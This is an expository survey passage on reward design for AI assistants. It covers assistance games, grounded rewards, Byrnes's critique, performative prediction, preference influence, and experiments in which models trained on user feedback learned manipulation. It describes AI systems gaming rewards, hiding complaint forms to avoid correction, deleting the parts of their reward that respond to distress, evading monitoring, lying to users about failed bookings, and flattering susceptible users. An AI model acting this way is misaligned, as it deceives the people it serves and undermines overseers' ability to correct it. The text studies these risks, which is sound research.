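The gain in that formula comes entirely from what the person knows and the robot does not. The gain shrinks as the robot learns, and it can become negative if the person sometimes makes mistakes. In the table, $p$ is the assistant's probability that the hill course is good for the user. The last column assumes the user answers wrongly 10% of the time, whether the course is good or bad.

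| $p$ | Start without asking | Drop the plan | Ask a user who is always right | Ask a user who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

With this user, the assistant does better by ignoring the veto once $p$ exceeds about 0.947. Even with a user who is always right, the assistant does better not to ask when $p$ is above 0.975 if the annoyance of each question subtracts half a point.

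Once a machine has learned everything it can from people, its remaining uncertainty about what they want no longer affects how it treats them. The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of *fully updated deference*. The machine can average over the remaining possibilities and maximise the result, and if the result favours staying switched on, it has no reason to accept being switched off. Russell concedes the mathematics, noting that uncertainty that nothing can resolve can be averaged out of any decision problem, which leaves an ordinary problem with a definite objective. The averaging is invalid only while more evidence may still arrive.

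One reply is that deference should end at some point. An automated car should not stop on a motorway because a toddler has pressed the off button. If the assistant's 95% confidence is accurate, it will be right 95 times in 100 when it overrules the user, and the user gains on average. There is also usually more to learn about people's preferences, since they face new situations and often do not know what they want until they try it.

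This reply depends on the assistant's confidence being accurate. Suppose it believes $p=0.97$ when the true figure is 0.7, perhaps because its model of users leaves out old injuries. It starts the course without asking, which is worth 1 on average, whereas asking the fallible user would have been worth 5.7. Further evidence can't correct this if the assistant never considered the truth possible. Russell's theorems also depend on assumptions about which preferences the robot's starting beliefs allow for. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Anca Dragan, shows that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally, but that this advantage shrinks when the robot's model of the person is wrong. The paper suggests that robots should decide when to obey and lean towards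 obedience.

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in small worlds, because the robot has to plan over every goal the person might have and predict how the person will respond. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell and colleagues, reports the first method to work at a larger scale. An assistant helps a player build in Minecraft without being told which of more than $10^{400}$ possible buildings the player wants. The method extends the game-playing program AlphaZero with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and rewards, and plans with those predictions. It outperformed standard reinforcement learning and imitation of human helpers, and in a study with human players it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. This is progress on computation, but a harder problem remains, because the method still assumes that the person has a definite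 goal. That assumption fits a Minecraft player with a building in mind, but it may not fit a user who wants to get fitter.

### Rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton set out their alternative in April 2025, in the paper that the fitness example comes from. They object that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater usually scores an answer before anyone has acted on it, which they call *prejudgement*. A system trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate.

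A *grounded reward* is computed from observed consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor, measured carbon dioxide for a climate project, or tensile strength for a new material. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting consequences they have experienced, such as whether a cake tasted good or how tired they felt after exercise. An expert's approval of the recipe or a trainer's opinion of the exercise programme is not grounded, because it is a guess about the consequences.

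The distinction is useful, but it is a matter of degree. The thumbs-up ratings that helped make ChatGPT sycophantic came from users reacting to real answers. Those ratings were grounded in how the answer felt to read, and they arrived before most users could have found out whether the advice was good. Later ratings are better evidence, but there are fewer of them. Grounding also doesn't protect a measure from Goodhart's law. A step counter clipped to a dog still records steps that were taken, but the count no longer shows how much the owner walked.

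Silver and Sutton note that a system built to maximise a single signal, such as profit or step count, cannot be steered towards whatever a particular user wants. They suggest one possible solution, in which a neural network takes the system's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number as the reward. For "help me learn Spanish", it might return exam results. The user's satisfaction would adjust the network over time, changing which signals it uses and how it weighs them. They describe this as *bi-level optimisation*, in which the top level optimises user feedback and the lower level optimises grounded signals.

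### The two levels written out

Let $r_\phi$ be the reward network with adjustable parameters $\phi$, let $x_t$ be everything it receives at step $t$, and let $f_t$ be the user's feedback. Silver and Sutton give no formulas, but the two levels can be written as follows:

$$\text{inner:}\quad \pi_\phi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_\phi(x_t)\Bigr]$$

$$\text{outer:}\quad \phi^{*}=\arg\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}\Bigl[\sum_t f_t\Bigr]$$

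The inner level trains the policy on a given reward. The outer level tries different rewards and keeps those that produce policies the user likes.

For example, a user might have nine spare hours a week to divide between exercise and extra sleep. The inner reward is $w\ln(\text{exercise})+(1-w)\ln(\text{sleep})$, where the logarithm makes each further hour worth less than the last. This reward is highest when the user exercises for $9w$ hours. The user would be happiest with six hours of exercise, and their satisfaction is 10 minus the square of the distance from six, but neither the assistant nor the developer knows this.

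| Weight $w$ | Exercise (hours) | Extra sleep (hours) | User's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| 0.80 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 0.67 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.50 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7.8 |

Four ratings are enough to show that the weight should be near two thirds, while the assistant may need thousands of sensor readings to find the best plan for each weight. Silver and Sutton have this difference in mind when they argue that a small amount of human data could support a large amount of autonomous learning.

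The structure is older than their paper. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto separated the reward an agent learns from, $r$, from a *fitness* $F$ that scores its whole history $h$ from outside, much as evolution scores an animal. The *optimal reward* is the one whose learner ends up with the most fitness:

$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(h)\mid \text{agent learns from } r\bigr]$$

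They ran a search over rewards for an agent in a small grid with food in one place and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and its fitness depended only on how often it was not hungry, but the best reward also depended on thirst. An agent with unlimited time to learn would not need this, because it could work out from hunger alone that it should drink. A limited agent learns faster when drinking is rewarded directly. Silver and Sutton likewise call their lower-level reward an "intrinsic reward function". By this account, a reward that differs from the real goal can help, as long as something else keeps checking the agent's results against that goal.

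Searches of this type have beaten human designers on tasks where a computer can check the goal with little computation. In *Eureka* (2023), Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write reward functions as code, trained simulated robots on each one, and gave the results back to the model to improve them. These rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), a team including Silver and Singh searched for the rule by which agents update themselves. An outer loop learned the rule, and an inner loop trained agents with it. The rule found on 57 Atari games reached a typical score of nearly 14, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 1. It beat the existing rules and also did well on games that weren't used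 in the search.

In these experiments, a simulator supplied the outer score as often as the researchers liked. Feedback on a user's satisfaction arrives slowly and depends on mood, and the user cannot be reset for another attempt. The results show that an outer loop can find better inner objectives than people can write, but it is still unclear whether users' ratings can replace a simulator's score. Cursor's coding agent is closer to the proposed use, but its outer loop consists of engineers who rewrite the reward by hand.

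### Byrnes's three premises

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that Silver and Sutton's plan would produce systems indifferent to human welfare. He agrees with them that the most powerful future systems will learn mainly by reinforcement, and his argument applies to those systems. He largely excludes language models because they get most of their behaviour by imitating human text.

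*Every reward in the search space can be gamed.* A capable system rewarded for the user's heart rate, sleep and steps could score highly by threatening the user into exercising, or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker and drugging the user to sleep. A system given five years to "help me learn Spanish" could accumulate money by any available means in case it proved useful, or bribe the examiner. Adding the user's feedback to the reward would not prevent gaming, because the system could coerce the feedback. Byrnes supports the premise by inviting anyone to write down a reward function for human well-being and offering to explain how a system could game it.

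Byrnes's premise generalizes from many failures and remains unproven. A theorem by Skalse and colleagues gives it some support by showing that, when every policy is available, nearly all proxies lack a guarantee against misranking policies. But the theorem covers any misranking, however small, while the premise requires each reward to have a disastrous optimum that the system can find and reach. The premise becomes more plausible as systems become more capable, because a system with few powers cannot threaten anyone.

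*Choosing among gameable rewards does not help.* Byrnes pictures the reward network as 100 adjustable weights, one for each real-world signal, which a smaller learning program sets by consulting two buttons marked "good" and "bad". (He admits that the paper's description is vague and that he may have misread it.) If every setting of the weights leads to dangerous behaviour, he argues, no method of choosing among them will help. In a later post, *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he adds that a wider search would take too much computation. Evolution did find rewards that make most people care about one another, but it used far more computation than developers have. Byrnes cites a 2020 estimate by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that comes to about as much as training GPT-5 a quadrillion times. Developers have enough computation to tune only a handful of parameters in a reward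 whose form they wrote themselves, and he expects every system in such a family to behave ruthlessly.

*Trial and error stops working once a system anticipates correction.* Engineers already build useful systems from flawed rewards by watching what goes wrong, switching the system off, changing something and starting again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working for some time. It fails when a system can plan around the engineers' intervention as it would any other obstacle, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Such a system would behave well while the engineers could still stop it. He thinks early signs of trouble may not help much, because engineers would train away the visible symptom and carry on.

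Whether an assistant gains by avoiding a correction depends on how heavily it discounts future points. Suppose the present formula gives the assistant 10 points a day for an exhausting regime. If the user complains, the developer will revise the formula, and the assistant will switch to a gentler regime that the present formula would score at 6. An assistant that evaluates its plans by the present formula therefore loses 4 points a day if the user complains. The total discounted loss is 40 points with $\gamma=0.9$, a horizon of about ten days, and 8 points with $\gamma=0.5$. If the assistant would lose 20 points by hiding the complaint form, it gains overall from hiding it when $\gamma=0.9$ but not when $\gamma=0.5$.

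This suggests giving the system a short horizon. Byrnes accepts that an assistant rewarded only for the next hour would have little reason to resist correction, but it would also lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He points to MONA, a method from another group at Google DeepMind, which trains a system to look only one step ahead and relies on a human overseer to consider the long term and approve or reject each step in advance. Silver and Sutton hope to avoid this kind of human prejudgement. They also want systems to find strategies that people cannot understand, which the MONA researchers consider dangerous. Byrnes regretfully considers MONA too limiting.

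### Silver's and Sutton's answers

Silver had addressed part of this on Google DeepMind's podcast, in a passage that Byrnes quotes. The presenter, Hannah Fry, pointed out that a system told to lower someone's resting heart rate could bring it to zero. Silver answered that human feedback would sit above the metrics. He said that in the thought experiment of a machine that covers the world in paperclips, the first distress the paperclips caused would change the combination of signals, and the system would start optimising for something else. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

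His answer concerns the second premise. A reward that would be disastrous if a system pursued it without limit may do no harm if the system pursues it for a week and then receives a different one. No reward in the family has to be safe, as long as each is revised before the damage becomes serious. Cursor's engineers have worked this way, and every reward they have used so far has had a gap in it. Byrnes does not deny that this works today, so the disagreement is about the third premise and timing.

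Byrnes also argues that a system able to edit its own reward could delete the part that responds to distress before that part had ever operated. Many reinforcement learning systems choose between plans by consulting a *value function*, a learned estimate of future reward. If no user has ever been distressed, the response to distress has never affected the reward, so the value function does not reflect it. The system could therefore delete that part without lowering its own estimate of future reward. Similarly, people refuse to try an addictive drug that would be rewarding because their present judgement is against it, and some addicts take medicines that block the reward. Developers could reduce the problem by exposing the system to many mild cases of distress in training, but this would help only if the system generalised correctly from mild cases to severe ones.

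Evidence on the third premise is thin and mixed. Anthropic's deliberately mistrained Hacker-Opus was willing to tamper with its reward function and repeatedly tried to evade monitoring, but Anthropic found no sign that it tried to preserve itself. A commenter on Byrnes's post thought that commercial pressure would force a solution, because a system that games its reward would also write papers and code that do not work, and nobody would pay for them. Byrnes replied that a simple reward button would avoid the commercial problem. For example, the owner could tell the system to make a billion dollars and press the button only after the money had arrived and lawyers had checked it. A business could profit from such a system until the system became able to seize the button. He conceded that the button would not produce good safety research, because people cannot reliably tell whether an argument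 about safety is correct.

After Sutton replied to him on X, Byrnes wrote a post attributing two objections mainly to Sutton: that choosing an AI's reward infringes its autonomy, and that people who treat AIs well can expect the same in return. Byrnes answers the first by saying that his own inborn drives, which he did not choose, led him to love his children, and he does not feel less free for it. Somebody has to write the reward anyway, since there is no neutral default. He answers the second by saying that many Native Americans were generous to European settlers, and it did not protect them.

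In other public remarks, Sutton has also objected to the aim of controlling what AI systems value. At a 2023 event described in Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it may be desirable, even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he called the reward function "arbitrary", saying that for a chess program it is winning and for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts. When Patel suggested instilling good values in AI systems as parents do in children, Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone could agree on, and said that change should be voluntary, not imposed. These objections do not address Byrnes's premises about whether the control would work, and they fit poorly with a paper that offers its reward network as a way to steer a system towards whatever its user wants.

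### One reward at the top

Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that the whole arrangement can also be seen as having a single objective. Grounded human feedback would be one fixed reward, which the system would maximise by constructing and optimising an inner reward. On this reading, when the developer changes the weights in the fitness formula in week twelve, the change corrects an error without altering the objective.

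Byrnes doubts that the two descriptions are exactly equivalent, and the formulas bear him out. Let $F(\pi)$ be the total feedback that a policy earns. Then

$$\max_{\phi}F(\pi_\phi)\ \leq\ \max_{\pi}F(\pi)$$

because the outer level can choose only among policies that are best for some inner reward, while a system that maximised feedback directly could choose any policy at all. In the example with nine spare hours, a user who would be happiest joining a running club will never get that suggestion, since no weighting of exercise and sleep produces it. The same restriction could keep out some harmful policies. An assistant trained on heart rate and sleep gets nothing, at the inner level, for coaxing the user into a good review. The protection weakens as the reward network becomes more flexible, and Silver and Sutton want it to be flexible, with the user's own messages among its inputs.

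Byrnes's answer to the footnote is that a system could still raise a fixed feedback reward by pressuring users or changing them. The reward then has the same weaknesses as any fixed proxy, with the user's reported satisfaction in place of the step count. Another difficulty is deciding how long feedback should keep shaping the system. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that a system will tend to learn to game the reward if the reward keeps reshaping its desires. If the reshaping stops early, the system's desires depend on accidents of early training and on how it extends old concepts to new situations. Byrnes sees no clearly better choice between the two. An assistant that stopped learning from its user after the first month would have no reason to influence the user's complaints, but it would still recommend hill runs after the user's knee gave out.

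## Feedback that the system can change

An assistant that keeps learning from its user also changes that user. A month of its advice changes how fit the user is, what they enjoy and what they complain about, and the developer then uses those complaints to revise the formula for the assistant's target. The assistant therefore causes some of the feedback used to set its target.

### Predictions that change what they predict

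A bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic app's forecast of a jam makes the jam less likely, because drivers avoid that road. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions *performative*, meaning that they influence the outcomes they predict.

Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with $D(\theta)$, the distribution that results from putting a model with parameters $\theta$ into use. If the loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a data point $z$, its *performative risk* is

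$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model's parameters affect both its loss and the data. Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining. They release a model, collect the data that follow, pick the model that would have done best on those data, and repeat. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data it would produce.

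Suppose the fitness assistant chooses only $\theta$, the length of a daily session in minutes. Each minute is worth $z$ points to the user, depending on how much they enjoy exercise, and strain costs $\theta^2/2$ points. The loss is the net benefit with its sign reversed:

$$\ell(z;\theta)=-z\theta+\frac{\theta^2}{2}$$

For any fixed $z$, the best session lasts $z$ minutes. But enjoyment grows with practice, so suppose the average $z$ is $10+0.25\theta$ when sessions last $\theta$ minutes. Starting from $\theta=0$, retraining sets the session to 10 minutes, then 12.5, then 13.125, and settles at about 13.33. Putting the average into the loss gives a performative risk of $-10\theta+\theta^2/4$, which is lowest at 20 minutes.

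| Session (minutes) | Average value of a minute, and so the session retraining chooses next | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 75 |
| 13.33 | 13.33 | 88.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 100 |
| 30 | 17.5 | 75 |

Retraining does not find the best session length because it always takes the user's current enjoyment as given. Even if the developer set the session to 20 minutes, the next round of retraining would cut it to 15.

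Retraining may also fail to settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a suitably smooth and curved loss, it converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. In this example, the number multiplying $\theta$ in the average must be below 1. If the average is $10+1.2\theta$, the sessions run 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues also used real credit data to simulate loan applicants who adjusted three of their ten recorded traits to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the adjustments were small and diverged when they were large.

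Some problems have no stable point. For example, if drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts at least a 50% chance of a jam, and fill it otherwise, the retrained app will alternate forever between predicting a jam and predicting a clear road. Developers can add a penalty that limits how much each retraining changes the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews this method and several others. These methods are designed to reach a stable point, which may not be a good one.

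*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable point can be the worst point available. Suppose the user has no initial liking for exercise, so that the average $z$ is $0.75\theta$. Retraining from 20 minutes gives 15, then 11.25, and eventually 0. The user then gets no exercise and no enjoyment, and the data support zero as the right length. Yet any other length would have been better, and 20 minutes would have earned 100 points. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas confirmed but cannot tell whether the ideas are sensible outside it.

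One remedy is to estimate how the data respond to the model and then optimise with that estimate. For a fitness assistant, this means planning how to change what the user enjoys. That seems harmless if the user comes to like exercise, but predictive accuracy alone would not reveal a less welcome change. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape outcomes even though no efficient test can distinguish their predictions from the true results.

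### When the person's judgement changes

In the exercise example, the formula for net benefit stayed the same while enjoyment changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which the standard of judgement itself changes. In one example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

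The usual model of reinforcement learning has a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's *cognitive state* $c$, which includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they evaluate things. The system's actions can change this state. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_c(s,a)$, which can score any step, including one taken while the person was in a different cognitive state. They call this model a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. A problem of this kind is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach.

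In another of their examples, Bob has two cognitive states. At each step a system either shows him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state he never wants to see the content, even if he were to become a believer, but once converted he always wants to see it, even if he were to stop believing. No policy satisfies both preferences, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

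Now suppose the system maximises Bob's reward as he judges it at each step. The first piece of conspiracy content loses 100 points, because natural Bob judges it, and every later piece earns 100. The total is zero after two steps and 100 after three, so from the third step on, converting him earns more than leaving him alone.

Most people would side with natural Bob, but the mathematics gives no reason to prefer his judgement. In an example with the same structure, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge, but once exercise has energised her, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with the energised Diana, although she corresponds to converted Bob. Recording the person's cognitive state as part of the system's state doesn't determine whose judgement should count.

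### Influence incentives and the horizon

We can only tell whether a system influenced someone if we know how that person would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare each policy with an *inaction policy*, which always does nothing. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best under it makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would under inaction.

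They prove that long horizons create such incentives in a broad class of cases. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states, no randomness and two reward functions, where only the system can trigger the change from one to the other and nothing can undo it. Suppose the best long-run average reward after the change is higher, by any fixed margin, than the best average without it. Then a system that maximises total reward, with each step scored by the reward function in force at that step, will cause the change if the horizon is long enough. The system loses a limited amount of reward by causing the change, but the gain recurs at every step. If converting someone loses 300 points and then earns one extra point a day, the system recovers the loss after 300 days.

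Byrnes's suggestion of a short horizon would therefore remove some incentives to influence users and some incentives to resist correction. A system that looks only one step ahead cannot learn a ten-step plan to influence users, and it won't accept a worse result now for a better one later. But it also won't account for harms that appear after that step.

Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example. Suppose an honest video earns 5 points each time, whereas clickbait earns 8 points once and leaves the user so cynical that every later video earns 2. Clickbait earns more over one step (8 points to 5), the totals are equal over two, and honest videos earn more over three (15 to 12). Clickbait changes the user's judgement too, and here a longer horizon removes the incentive to show it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. There is no general rule for whether to lengthen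 or shorten the horizon, because the same system may be able to influence people in some ways that raise its score quickly and others that raise it slowly.

### Eight candidate objectives

The alternative is to decide explicitly whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so. The table applies each to Bob in his natural state.

| Objective | Whose judgement scores each step | Result for Bob |
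|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Converted, if the horizon is three steps or more |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converted, even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Left alone |
| Natural shifts reward | The judgement the person would have had at that step without the system | Left alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system may not alter how that judgement develops | Left alone |
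| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, with no later step counting | Left alone |
| Privileged reward | One judgement that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| Unanimous improvement over inaction | Every judgement the person could reach, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing | Left alone |

Diana's problem has the same structure as Bob's, so every objective that leaves Bob alone also leaves Diana on the couch. To treat the two differently, a designer would have to choose which judgement to favour in each case, and there are far too many cases to do that for a general-purpose assistant.

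A recommender system that counts clicks as they happen is roughly maximising real-time reward. Final reward is based on the idea that people judge best in hindsight, but it leaves out what they thought before the system influenced them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward because raters judge an answer after reading it, which rewards flattery and hiding information. The flattering GPT-4o update fits this pattern.

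If everything is scored by a person's initial preferences, the system gains nothing by changing them to ones that are easier to satisfy, but Carroll and colleagues show two ways in which this approach fails. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system keeps him one. If he stopped believing the theories by chance, it would convert him again. Asking him regularly what he wants may not help, because once converted, he would ask for more of the same.

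The other failure comes from an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he would hate being a poet. A system that maximises Derek's initial reward pushes him into poetry, which destroys the preference it is serving, and keeps him there while he rates his life at −10 a step. Ignoring future preferences in the score therefore doesn't stop a system from changing them. They add that the later dissatisfaction can be arbitrarily large.

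The natural shifts objective would let Bob change his mind in the ways he would have anyway. It does not help Derek, who would have gone on dreaming of poetry without the assistant, so his ambition still determines the score. It also leaves out the goal of helping people judge better than they would on their own.

The constrained objective protects Derek because the system is not allowed to change his judgement at all. But in most of the examples, the best policy under this constraint is to do nothing. A fitness assistant that must never change how its user feels about exercise can do little to help.

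Myopic reward still favours clickbait and prevents planning. Privileged reward works if the designer picks a judgement that leads to good behaviour, but a system can undermine that judgement while pursuing it, as with Derek.

The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, permits influence if every possible version of the person considers the result no worse than having no system. Among the policies that meet this test, it selects one that cannot be improved for any version without making another worse off. A teacher whose pupils are glad of the lessons both before and after taking them would meet the test. Bob and Diana each have a version that objects to anything except inaction, so the system would not act in either case. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such cases developers might ask whether to build the system at all.

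These examples are tiny, with rewards chosen to make a point, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The comparison with inaction is also less solid than it looks. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people form many preferences while they are choosing, acting or answering questions. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than its death rate, although both figures carry the same information. If asking someone what they want helps to form the answer, there may be no untouched preference to protect. The paper proposes governing how systems influence the development of preferences, instead of only satisfying people's current preferences.

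Carroll and colleagues think there may be no definitive notion of the best policy when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people without such a notion help friends and children whose preferences change, in ways that others find acceptable.

### Language models trained on users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn to influence the people who rate them. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

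They chose four settings in which pleasing the user and serving the user could come apart:

- a therapy chatbot whose users wanted encouragement in harmful habits;
- a booking assistant whose booking tool failed, which the user could not see;
- an adviser to people wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking;
- a chatbot answering questions on divisive political topics.

Within a few rounds the model learned harmful behaviour in all four. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence. The booking assistant told users that their booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The adviser left out the dangers of what users were considering, and the political chatbot agreed with even the most extreme views. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also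 learned harmful behaviour.

In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users susceptible, with backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. With just 2% of users susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even without an explicit hint that a user was gullible. At that rate, a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of missing every susceptible user.

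Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. Models trained on susceptible users often scored no worse than before on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and with 2% of users susceptible the scores did not change. Mixing safety examples into the training, even as 75% of the data, barely reduced the harm but improved the test scores. Using a second model to discard harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting it stopped the lies and left the assistant steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

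The main weakness is that the researchers simulated the users and wrote their susceptibility themselves. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users rate in this way. They also cited a study with human raters, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which reported that training on feedback made models better at convincing people of wrong answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found major bugs in that study that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected and reran one of its experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim.

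### What a model does when it cannot tell users apart

A system can target susceptible users only if it has some clue about who they are. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The opening message gave little sign of which users these were. The researchers varied the share of such users from 0% to 50% and tested the resulting models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong and readers vote on the answer.

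Without validation-seekers in training, the model told about 34% of the posters whom readers had judged at fault that they were not in the wrong, the same as before training. That figure rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 points added to the share of validation-seekers. The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who were not as well as before, but it endorsed both more readily. Asking the model to tell them directly if they were wrong did not measurably protect at-fault posters. Endorsement rose by 11 points among those who asked and by 13 among those who did not. When the researchers let the model see each user's goal during training, it endorsed the validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with the others.

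A simple calculation connects the two experiments. Suppose a validating answer scores 1 point with a user who wants validation and 0.4 with anyone else, while a frank answer scores 0.2 and 0.6. A model that can recognise validation-seekers scores highest by validating them and being frank with everyone else, however few validation-seekers there are. If the model cannot recognise them, it has to treat all users alike, and validation scores higher on average once validation-seekers make up more than 20% of users. In real conversations the gap between the two answers varies, so as the share of validation-seekers grows, validation gradually becomes the higher-scoring answer in more conversations. Hiding users' traits from a model would protect a small susceptible group from targeting, but a larger group would change the answers that everyone gets.

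Zhang and colleagues also tested published models that other developers had trained for empathy. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more often than their base models did. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the models differed from their base versions in several ways. Standard benchmarks of sycophancy and empathy again did not detect the change.

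### Evidence from audiences and products

Two experiments looked at persuasion more directly. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models on simulated audiences' reactions to sales pitches, election campaigns and social media posts. In all three settings, better performance consistently came with more misaligned behaviour. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model trained to persuade one other model also became better at persuading two different ones, so it had learned more than the quirks of a single listener. The listeners in both experiments were language models, and people may be harder or easier to persuade.

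Training on users' reactions has produced cruder effects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that learned to overuse "bye, sending love!" because similar messages had often received love reactions. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% under moderate optimisation and 2.8% under aggressive optimisation. The researchers limited the problem by trying different weights on the user signal. The model could get more love reactions by creating the occasions when people tend to give them, without changing anyone's preferences.

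*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes work with live users on a much larger scale, covering 15 generations of Meta's social chatbot, most of which ran on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta found signals from users too noisy to serve as the main reward, so it relied mostly on comparisons by trained annotators. To select training examples, it used predictions of whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs up. In seven-day public tests, seven of eight versions raised engagement, and the best raised engagement depth by 19.4%. A rise over one week could mean that the chatbot got better, but it could equally mean that the chatbot made people want to talk to it more than they would choose to on reflection.

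Changes in users can take longer than a week to develop. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a study in which three weeks of repeated interaction with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. It cautions that the evidence does not yet establish a full cycle in which sycophancy, manipulation and loss of privacy feed one another. To look for this cycle, a company would have to follow users for months and compare them with people whose chatbot did not learn from their reactions.

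## Learning with no fixed external objective

Some researchers study learning without a target fixed in advance. In online learning, the losses that rate a system's choices may change every round. Novelty search selects behaviour for being new. Recent proposals go further and let an agent choose its own goals or regulate itself without a training objective. For the most part, these methods still have a fixed objective at a higher level, in the rule that judges the results, defines what is new or picks the goals. Identifying that fixed part shows what each method still needs from its designers.

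### Doing nearly as well as the best fixed choice

Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, a textbook, introduces the subject with a guessing game. In each round an adversary secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player pays the square of the error. If the adversary drew every number from one distribution, the best guess would be its mean, and a fair test would be how much more the player paid than someone who always guessed the mean. When the adversary may pick any numbers at all, there is no mean to aim for in advance, but a similar test still works. After $T$ rounds, one finds the single guess that would have cost least overall and subtracts its cost from the player's. The difference is the player's *regret*:

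$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(x_t)-\min_{u}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u)$$

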